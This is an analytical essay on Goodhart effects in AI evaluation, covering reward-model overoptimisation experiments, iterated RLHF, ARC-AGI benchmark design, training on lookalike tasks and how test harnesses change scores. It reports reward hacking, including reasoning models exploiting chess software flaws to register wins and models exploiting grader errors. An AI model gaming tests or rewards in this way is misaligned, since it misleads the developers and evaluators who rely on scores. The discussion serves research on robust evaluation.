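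Raising the cut-off score can even lower the expected ability of the systems selected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, expected ability rises with the cut-off and then stays level, which they call a weak Goodhart effect. With power-law errors, as in the table, expected ability rises and then falls, and score and ability become negatively correlated among the top systems, which they call a strong Goodhart effect. The strong effect occurs because a power-law error that exceeds a high threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. A weak system needs a larger error to pass the cut-off, so it tends to overshoot by more and finish ahead of stronger systems.

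El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for errors with a power-law tail. If score and ability have correlation ρ, the fraction selected should be no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half, and selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be too strict. When ability also had a power-law tail, they saw a strong effect only when selecting about one in four million, although the rule would have set the limit at one in 256.

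A score out of 100 cannot contain an infinitely large error, so no real test reaches these limits. In practice, a designer needs to know whether one trick can change a system's score by more than the real differences between systems do. For example, if a single automatic grader awards most of the points, a model that learns to exploit the grader's errors could gain more points than any real improvement would bring.

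The larger weakness is the assumption of independence. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, converted here to the IQ scale, a test measures every system perfectly except those within 15 points of the average, whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30. The errors average zero at every level of ability and have thin tails. But as the cut-off score rises, almost every system above it comes from the badly measured middle group, whose ability is at most 115.

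In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the test's error has the same mean and variance at every level of ability, but its tails are heaviest for the weakest systems. As scores rise, expected ability then falls without limit. Sanghi and Dowe's small program was a mild instance of this, since it had almost no general ability but a close to average IQ score.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence between ability and error does little harm when the two are jointly normal and ability varies more than error. In that case, expected ability still rises without limit as scores rise. In a heavy-tailed example, expected ability fell to its minimum, and fell faster when the error had a lighter tail. So a designer can't judge the danger from the error's tail alone, and also needs to know which systems have the large errors.

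### An experiment with a known truth

These effects are hard to measure because nobody knows the true ability of a real system. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem in a study of reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer and which developers use as a score to optimise. In place of human judgement, they treated the scores of one reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. The proxy's score corresponds to a test score, and the gold model's score corresponds to capability.

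They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model itself towards answers that the proxy rates highly. For both, they measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for sixty thousand. With d as the square root of KL, these curves fitted the change in gold reward, R:

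best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

In both cases, the gold reward rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still fit.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model five times larger gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

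Independent normal errors would have produced a steady rise, so they cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal effects, because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Heavy tails are a less likely explanation, since Kwa and colleagues later found that the scores of two open reward models were consistent with thin tails. They suspect that error and quality are dependent, meaning that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse.

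The experiment used GPT-3 models, and the researchers warned that the curves might not hold for systems capable of adversarial strategies. Later systems are capable of such strategies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which, when told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

### What later research changed

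The rise and fall also appears in other settings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a case involving an actual benchmark. It varied the strength of DPO training on the model Mistral-7B, whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at a setting where the model did badly on separate probes of its logic. A developer who relied on GSM8K alone would have chosen that setting.

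Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. In their model, the attainable gain grows in proportion to

√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL. Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no further benefit and risks a decline. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted form explained about 95 to 99 percent of the variation in peak gains. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape.

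Multiplying the number of comparisons by ten raises the safe K by only 2.3. Leaving constants aside, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 40 percent. If the number of comparisons corresponds loosely to the number of tasks in a test, a designer should not expect a very long test to withstand much more optimisation than a moderately long one.

Replacing the proxy as optimisation proceeds works better. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, each time collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers and retraining the proxy. The gap between proxy and gold reward tended to shrink. Keeping all earlier comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. However, most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Models that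 continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover, while restarting from the original model was safer. A refreshed test may likewise fail to undo what a developer's system learned from the old one.

Combining several proxies also helps, up to a point. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that ensembles hold up better when their members differ from the first stage of training onwards, but all members share some failures. Averaging ten benchmarks has the same limitation if a single trick, such as writing longer answers, raises the score on all ten.

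### Whether a test could be immune

Strictly, no useful test is immune to optimisation unless it is equivalent to the capability it is meant to measure. Aouad and colleagues summarise a 2022 result by Joar Skalse and colleagues on "unhackable" rewards, where raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward. Except in trivial cases, the proxy must rank all possible policies in the same order as the true reward. A finite test will not do that for every system anyone could build.

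But developers have limited money and time, so instead of choosing among all possible systems, they tend to take the easiest route to a higher score. Optimisation is harmless when that route is to improve the capability being tested, as with the driving test.

For a test to stay informative, gaming it has to cost more than improving the system for each additional point, not just on average. Suppose the next point costs a developer $1 million through better training and $3 million through gaming. The developer will then improve the system. Once the easy improvements are used up, a point of real capability may cost $5 million, and gaming becomes cheaper although the test hasn't changed. The cost of gaming can also fall, because a trick that took months to find may cost almost nothing to reuse. A test can therefore stay informative about weak systems but not about the best ones.

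*CodeReviewBench* (2026) is a serious attempt to meet the condition. It scores AI code review tools by whether developers act on their suggestions. To fake a high score, a company would have to change the behaviour of thousands of independent developers. Flooding them with trivial suggestions backfires, because ignored suggestions lower the tool's precision. According to the paper, the most sophisticated strategy left is to make suggestions that developers act on, which is what the benchmark is meant to reward. This is mostly true, but a persuasive suggestion can be wrong, and a tool could learn to favour changes that are easy to accept over changes that matter. *CodeReviewBench* recommends using the score alongside qualitative evaluation.

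Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance how much optimisation a measure will withstand. According to the theorems, this depends on the tail of the difference between the measure and the true goal. For a general-purpose system, the true goal is something like satisfying human preferences, which no one can write down as a formula, so the tail is unknown too. They add that a complex goal leaves many unconstrained dimensions along which the difference can grow, which makes a strong Goodhart effect a plausible default. They conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

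The first part of the argument is persuasive as a claim about proof, because testing a few dozen existing systems reveals little about one-in-a-million errors, and optimisation selects for exactly those errors. The claim about the default is weaker, because the theorems cover only particular distributions, most of them with independent errors. If errors are dependent, either outcome is possible.

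Designers can still sample a goal that nobody can write as a formula, for instance by having experts grade a system's work on new problems. Gao and colleagues predicted the gold reward well beyond the range of their data, but they had a gold model to consult and made the prediction for only one method of optimisation. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, so a forecast made for one training method may fail for another.

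With a second, more expensive measure, a designer can also notice the separation as it happens. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, proposes two indicators. The first is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window, which falls towards zero or below as they separate. The other, the regret gap, is

gap = rise in proxy − c × rise in true reward

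where c is the rate at which the two rose together during the first tenth of training. If the score initially rose two points for each point of ability, and has since risen 30 points while ability has risen 10, the gap is 30 − 2 × 10 = 10 points.

The regret gap is a safer measure for a test designer than the correlation among top scorers. Majka and El-Mhamdi showed that in the normally distributed case this correlation tends to zero even while ability keeps rising, so a low correlation may be a false alarm. But the gap is accurate only if score and ability rose in step at the start. If developers were already tuning to the test by then, c is too high and the gap understates the problem.

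Both indicators detect the separation only after it has begun. This is usually tolerable for a test, since the examiner can withdraw the score and correct the ranking. Maier and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that might resist correction, and there is a stronger case for setting a limit in advance for those systems.

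## Writing tasks that cannot be prepared for

Before any gaming begins, a designer can write tasks that are hard to prepare for. Developers can train a system on the test tasks themselves or on lookalikes, which are other tasks of the same type that they collect or generate. Most ways of writing tasks offer some protection against memorised answers, but protecting a test against lookalikes is much harder.

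### Where tasks can come from

A test designer can pay experts to write new questions. A new question works for as long as it stays secret, because nobody can memorise its answer. The main cost is the experts' time. This cost rises as systems improve, because fewer people can write questions that the best systems cannot answer, and someone equally qualified has to check the answers. But a developer can hire similar experts to write practice questions, and a large AI company can usually afford more experts than a test designer can.

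A template lets an examiner produce many questions for the work of writing one. For example, a speed-and-distance problem with blanks for three numbers between 1 and 100 has a million variants. Memorising answers is then useless, but a system that has learned the routine for solving the template can solve every variant, so together they test little more than a single question would. Sanghi and Dowe's program had routines of this kind for number sequences. A developer who guesses the template can also generate practice material as easily as the examiner generates the test.

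The designer can also use tasks that appeared after a system's training data ends, such as problems from last month's contest. The designer doesn't have to write these tasks, but someone has to keep collecting and checking them, and each task loses its advantage once developers train on newer data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a model that beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model had presumably read no guides to that game, but it could have read a lot about the original Slay the Spire. A recent date therefore rules out copies of a task in the training data, but not similar tasks.

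In an interactive environment, the system has to work out the rules by acting and seeing what happens. The designer can also withhold the goal. Such a task has no answer key to leak, although a list of winning moves can serve as one. Existing games are a poor choice because models have read about them. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Greg Kamradt said of Pokémon that when a model plays a familiar game, an examiner can't separate what it learns during play from what it already knew. New games avoid this problem, but they cost more than any other kind of task because someone has to invent, program and test each one.

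### Why the grid puzzles seemed safe

Kamradt is president of the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded and that now maintains the ARC-AGI puzzles. The series has had three versions since 2019, each an attempt to write tasks that nobody could prepare for.

Versions 1 and 2 use grids of coloured squares. The test taker usually sees about three pairs of grids in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. It then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to construct the second. Hackett's *The biggest mistake in AI research* describes a typical rule: the pink squares stay where they are, and wherever three of them form an L, a yellow one fills the missing corner to complete a two-by-two block. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours, which software receives as the digits 0 to 9.

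Every task has its own rule, so remembering the solution to one does not solve another. Three examples are also too few for a system to learn the rule by statistics alone. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) adds that the puzzles need no language or specialised knowledge, only the ideas on Chollet's list, which people learn early in life. A system that has memorised an encyclopaedia should therefore have no advantage over a child. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) still say the benchmark's defining characteristic is that none of its tasks can be prepared for.

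For some years the results fitted this reasoning. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent of the private tasks with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models without a reasoning phase did badly, regardless of size. In 2024, the winning team reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, in which the model is trained further on each puzzle's examples during the test. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent. Hackett puts the list price at $456,000 for 100 puzzles.

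The foundation released a harder version in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people need about 300 seconds for each, up from 30. The best contest entry that year scored 24 percent. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), the foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85 percent on the private tasks, with the best at 91.25 percent.

### Training on lookalikes

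The original reasoning was incomplete because tasks can all be different and still be predictable as a group. Suppose each puzzle's rule is a sequence of three operations from a stock of 100, such as "mirror" or "fill the enclosed area". This gives a million possible rules, so an examiner could write hundreds of puzzles without repeating a rule. But a developer who generates three million random practice puzzles will cover about 95 percent of the rules.

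The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how developers can prepare a reasoning model for a test's private tasks. They ask the model to invent and solve puzzles like the public ones, check the solutions automatically, and train it on the reasoning that led to correct ones. They can then repeat the process with the improved model, for millions of puzzles. Grid puzzles suit this method because software can check whether a proposed rule reproduces the example grids. The method works even if the private tasks stay secret, as long as they resemble the public ones.

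In the toy example, combining five operations instead of three would create ten billion rules, and three million practice puzzles would cover only 0.03 percent of them. Version 2 relied on this kind of defence, which makes complete coverage impractical. But a system that has practised every operation separately only has to learn to combine them. Operations that appear in no public task would have been a better defence, and Hackett makes a similar criticism of version 2.

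The foundation believes that leading models have had such preparation, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours the benchmark assigns to those digits.

This is strong evidence that the model was trained on ARC material. Without such training, it would have had little reason to turn digits into colours, and two different colours picked at random from the right ten would both be correct only once in 90 attempts. But this reveals little about how the material got into the training data. The public tasks have been online since 2019, along with contest code, so the model could have learned the colours from an ordinary web crawl. The quotation does not show that anyone generated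 practice puzzles, let alone millions, or that the model scored higher as a result. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the preparation was deliberate or how much it helped.

An examiner could measure part of the effect by replacing the digits with arbitrary symbols or reassigning the colours. The rules would stay the same, so a large drop in the score would suggest the system depended on the familiar format. A system that had practised the underlying rules might still pass this check, so the examiner would also need puzzles with new rules.

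The contest entries are better evidence that lookalikes work, because their developers describe what they did. The team that won in 2024 trained its model on a large amount of synthetic puzzle data. The 2025 winner built on that system and, as Chollet and colleagues report, used a lot of synthetic data to improve it. These models were small, but the method does not depend on model size.

Some systems did fairly well with much less preparation. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is trying to solve. It solved 20 percent of the version 1 evaluation tasks. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports that a small model trained from scratch on about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden, reached 44 percent on the version 1 public evaluation set. Vakde notes that every concept needed for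 the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks. The two systems differ in other ways, so the extra puzzles do not account for the whole 24-point gap, but a system can evidently learn a good deal about the hidden tasks from the public ones.

Developers can also prepare by writing code. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that has no neural network and has learned nothing from the web. It uses hand-written detectors for common patterns to guide a search for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation tasks of version 2, about the same share as the third-placed team in 2025 solved of the private ones, and took 30 seconds of processor time per task.

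The rise from 24 to 91 percent on version 2 within about a year probably had several causes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. In this entry, several copies of an openly released language model write programs that transform the grids, test them on the examples and pass them to another agent for revision. Writing and testing programs is useful for much more than grid puzzles, so part of the rise may be real capability. But Frieder also trained one of the selected submissions with reinforcement learning, and attributes the result to many design and training choices together. The final score alone does not show how much of the result came from general skill and how much from specialised preparation.

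### The design of ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they avoid conventions such as green for "go". Each has a public name of four characters, because a descriptive name might reveal the goal.

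The benchmark has 135 games, which the foundation calls environments. The foundation published 25 as a demonstration and keeps 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks, and reserves the other 55 for its contest. Version 2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, so developers had plenty of material to imitate. In version 3, the private games outnumber the public ones by more than four to one.

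The private games also deliberately use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones, with little overlap, so a developer who generates a million variations on the 25 public games will still miss much of what the test contains. This is the most important change from the earlier versions because it is the only one aimed directly at lookalikes. However, the private games are also much harder, for people as well as for AI. If a system does worse on them than on the public games, the examiner can't tell whether the cause is unfamiliarity or difficulty.

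The foundation checks that games differ from one another by comparing the lengths of programs that solve them. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. Suppose each game needs 500 lines of code, 400 of which are the same in both. A joint program then needs 600 lines, 400 shared and 100 for each game. That is more than half of the 1,000 lines in the separate solutions, so the games count as different even though they share four fifths of their code.

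If all the programs are as short as possible, the test can reject almost nothing. A program that solves both games also solves the one that needs the longer program, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest program for that game, which is at least half the combined length of the two separate programs. The test would therefore reject two games only if their shortest programs were equally long and one program of that length solved both. Real programs are longer than necessary, so the test may reject more pairs in practice, but a designer who wants distinct tasks should set a stricter limit. At 30 percent, for instance, the two 500-line games would fail, because their joint program is 40 percent shorter than the two separate ones combined.

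Random play must not beat a level more than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation estimates the success rate by mapping the positions a player can reach and the moves between them. It tolerates occasional lucky wins on the opening level of each game, which is a tutorial. On the first level of one public game, for example, random play succeeds once in 355 attempts. The limit rules out blind guessing but not systematic search. Both leading entries in a 2025 trial contest explored as many actions as they could, and one used a network to predict which actions would change the picture.

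People also have to be able to finish the games. The foundation gave each game to ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. It sent rejected games back to their developers, who could watch recordings to see where players got stuck. In all, it tested 414 candidate games on 486 people.

The human testing was fairly cheap. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses, so testing a game with ten people cost roughly $128. If each participant came once, session fees totalled $56,000 to $68,000. Most of the money probably went to the game studio, which had a lead designer, eight other game developers and two engineers. The studio built its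 own software engine after finding a commercial one too slow. Thinking of new games was often harder than building them. Five AI companies sponsored the work, according to ARC Prize, so some of the money came from companies whose models the foundation tests.

### How the score works

Version 3 scores players by how few actions they need. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. With h as the baseline and a as the system's own number of actions,

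level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

An unfinished level scores zero. Each game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number because later levels require more understanding. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a system finishes the first four levels of a five-level game. It matches the human baseline on the first two and needs twice as many actions on the next two.

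| Level | Weight | Actions compared with baseline | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | the same | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | the same | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | twice as many | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | twice as many | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **15** | | | **4.75** |

The game score is 4.75 / 15, or about 32 percent. A system that finishes all five levels but always needs twice as many actions scores only 25 percent. The score combines whether a system can win with how few actions it needs, so a reader cannot work out either from the total. A designer who adopts this formula should also publish the share of levels completed.

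*ARC-AGI-3* gives the maximum score for a level as 115 percent in the text, but its formula squares the limit of 1.15, which gives about 132 percent. A further rule reduces the effect of this discrepancy by capping each game's score at the weighted share of levels completed. In the example this cap is 10/15, or 67 percent, and no game can exceed 100 percent. But extra credit on some levels can still make up for slow play on others. Under the formula, a system that earns the maximum on levels 1 to 4 can take 68 percent more actions than the baseline on level 5 and still score 100 percent for the game. If the maximum were 115 percent, it could take only about 20 percent more.

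The formula also assumes five levels, but the foundation's design rules require at least six. If the system in the table left a sixth level unfinished, the weights would sum to 21 and its score would fall from 32 percent to 23 percent. Reproducing published scores requires the scoring code as well as the paper.

Counting actions brings the test closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence but captures only part of it. The number of actions is a reasonable measure of E, the experience a system needs, but it does not measure P, the system's prior knowledge, so it does not penalise practice on similar games. It also leaves out reasoning between actions. A system that has worked out the rules can simulate thousands of moves internally and then play only the best ones, so a developer can lower the action count by using more computing power.

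### What "humans solve 100%" means

The foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of ten people finished each game. No single person has to have solved them all. This rule also lets some very hard games through. If only one person in ten can finish a game, it has a 26 percent chance of passing with ten random testers. If one in five can finish it, the chance is 62 percent. The foundation reports that six or more people solved many of the games, so the typical game is easier than the rule requires.

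OpenAI estimated from the official gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 percent. A low figure benefits OpenAI by making its own models look better, but the estimate is plausible given the formula. The baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it, and about half of them used more actions than that. Someone who finishes every level with 41 percent more actions than the baseline scores about 50 percent. Someone who matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gives up scores 40 percent. OpenAI gave its estimate beside results for the public games, which are easier, so the average tester might well score lower on the private sets.

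The two figures are compatible because one describes what somebody in a small group can do, and the other describes what a typical member of the group does. A system that scores 60 percent would beat the average tester but still fall short of the foundation's human baseline. Designers can avoid this confusion by publishing the distribution of individual human scores, so readers can see how many people a system has outperformed.

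### Can any fixed format last?

Hackett doubts that the move to games solves the underlying problem, and calls it a "new costume" for the same logic. Chollet wanted a test made of tasks that neither the system nor its developer had encountered. Hackett replies that developers who know the format can guess what the hidden tasks are like and prepare for them, and that a language model trained on text about puzzles and intelligence tests makes the guessing easier.

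Hackett thinks a test is safe only to the extent that developers cannot guess its content. One could build such a test by publishing only how to connect to it and a promise that an average person could pass. But then developers would have nothing to work towards, and the foundation wants its benchmark to guide research as well as measure it. Hackett doubts that any amount of disclosure serves both purposes.

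The foundation partly agrees, accepting in its paper that developers can raise their scores by training on synthetic games or by building strategies for this kind of game into the software around a model. It therefore tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. It can enforce this for the software, which it supplies, but it cannot see what a company trained its model on. About six months after the launch, a model from OpenAI scored 99.9 percent on the semi-private games in one of two test setups, and nobody can tell from the score whether training on lookalike games contributed.

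Hackett goes further and argues that training with rewards can produce only imitation, because real intelligence requires a system to have its own goals. If Hackett is right, no score on any version of the test would be evidence of intelligence. Better tasks cannot settle this dispute because it is about what intelligence is. A designer who wants to measure how well systems learn unfamiliar tasks can set the dispute aside and still take the objection about guessing seriously.

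The foundation has not answered Hackett by name, but it generally intends each version to be replaced. ARC Prize says the series is designed to evolve with the leading AI systems. This fits Chollet's criterion for artificial general intelligence, which is that it will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. According to TBPN Digest (2026), the foundation had begun work on version 4 by March 2026 and planned a fifth, intending to release one version a year if progress warranted it.

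Replacing formats is a workable answer to Hackett as long as new ones appear faster than developers can prepare for them. That looks difficult, since version 1 lasted five years, version 2 lasted less than two, and a system came close to the maximum on version 3 within about six months. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's objection to Detterman's battery also applies: a test that designers keep revising to defeat current machines does not measure a stable quality. A machine intelligence quotient must measure one, or scores on different versions can't be compared.

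Version 4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than the use of known ones. This could make lookalikes less useful, because the training loop depends on cheap, reliable checking, and software cannot easily check whether an idea is new and good. But the examiner has the same difficulty judging answers. Using human experts makes the test slow and expensive. If another model does the judging, developers can learn to exploit its errors, as in the reward-model experiments of Gao and colleagues.

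A designer can also measure the effect of a familiar format instead of trying to eliminate it. This requires a small batch of private tasks that people find about as hard as the main test, in a format no developer has seen. If a system scores 90 percent on the main test and 50 percent on the new batch, while people score 70 percent on both, much of the system's lead on the main test probably comes from familiarity with the format. Writing the batch takes far less work than writing a complete new version of the test, but the designer needs another unfamiliar format once developers have seen this one.

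## Fixing the conditions of the test

To test a language model, someone has to write the harness and decide which tools the model may use, how long it may reason and how much the run may cost. The score depends on these choices as well as on the model, and changing one of them can move the score further than switching to a competitor's model. ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, is a well-documented example because several organisations have run the same models on it under different conditions.

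### From below 1 percent to 99.9

The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the games in March 2026. In May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's study of 160 recorded runs, found that the models often noticed what a key did without working out the rule behind it, or mistook the game for Tetris or Breakout. They also failed to build on success. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did, then got stuck on the second level, where that idea no longer worked.

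In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games. OpenAI examined the runs and attributed much of the trouble to the harness. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the text it generates to work through a problem before acting. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans and inferences behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a 64-by-64 grid takes 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids.

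OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products. With retained reasoning, the model's earlier thinking stays in the conversation, so it doesn't have to work out the game again at every move. With compaction, the software summarises a conversation when it gets too long and continues from the summary, instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and its output shrank to about a sixth. These figures are for both settings together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

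The result casts some doubt on the May analysis. A model that loses its reasoning after each action will tend to repeat its mistakes, however well it can learn. But this explanation fits GPT-5.5 better than Opus. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, one point in dispute was whether the foundation had used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, one that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

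That headline compares scores from two different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on the semi-private ones, where Sol had done worse. If the new settings had raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor as its public score, it would have reached about 22 percent, still below Opus 5. But the factor might well differ between the two sets, so we can't tell from the published figures which model was better. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that Opus 5 also ran at only a single effort setting, one level below the maximum it used on the older puzzles, because the testing window was short.

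In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's memory features, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize published the scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
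|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference under the Standard harness but almost none with the adapter. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. More effort also made the runs cheaper on the whole, probably because a model that plans well needs fewer moves. Oddly, Astra scored only half as much with low effort as with none.

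OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9 percent score. The foundation runs each test once and does not average, so the gap between 99.9 and 98.6 percent may be chance, and quoting the best of six runs also favours lucky results. News reports compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own coverage did this. It gives the proper comparison as 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent, which is still an eightfold rise in less than two months.

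### A different leader under each harness

By December, which model came first also depended on the harness. Faisal reports that in the foundation's 4 December results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led under the Standard harness, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with an adapter. Fable's adapter score in the table below is inferred from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list with one score per model and no mention of the harness. The list's scores for the other two models match their adapter scores, so Fable's is presumably an adapter score too.

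| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The adapter added almost three times as much to Google's Gemini as to Fable, so treating all models alike did not affect them alike.

With adapters, all three models score so close to the ceiling that the remaining differences mean little. The Standard harness still spreads the models out, but that alone doesn't justify keeping it, because any handicap can do the same. Part of this spread reflects how well each model copes with losing its reasoning.

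The foundation's contest adds a third set of conditions, in which entries run offline on limited hardware. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. Frieder reached 75.56 percent on the public leaderboard with an openly released model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card and run for at most nine hours. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts, so they retained what they had learned when a conversation grew too long. The contest uses different private games, so its scores can't be compared exactly with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent, but a compressed open model with a good memory system seems to do about as well as a leading commercial model without one.

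### A common harness or the developer's own

The foundation wanted a minimal harness so that the test would measure the model rather than the skill of people who build software around it. Its president, Kamradt, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the aim is an accurate picture of the model, not the highest possible score.

An early experiment with Duke University supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent on one game without special software and 97.1 percent with a hand-built harness. On another game that the harness's builders didn't know, it scored 0 percent either way. The Decoder concludes that custom strategies don't transfer to new games. Two games and one model are thin evidence for a general rule, but they show how misleading an average could be. The harness would have raised the model's average over these two games from 0 to about 49 percent without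 making it any better at the unfamiliar game.

OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation. Even a minimal harness involves choices, and discarding a model's reasoning is a consequential one if the model was trained on the assumption that its reasoning would be kept. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use its newer interface with both settings on, as its products do. This advice benefits OpenAI by raising its models' scores, but the argument holds for any developer whose models work similarly.

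In a response quoted by The Decoder, Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings if the developer did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all users of its interface. He grants that using different settings for different developers makes the comparison less equal, but accepts this as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

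This rule excludes the Duke harness and admits retained reasoning, which seems right. It would be harder to apply to a memory feature that a developer tuned on thousands of similar games and then released to everyone. The examiner would have to know how the developer built the feature, but cannot even see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

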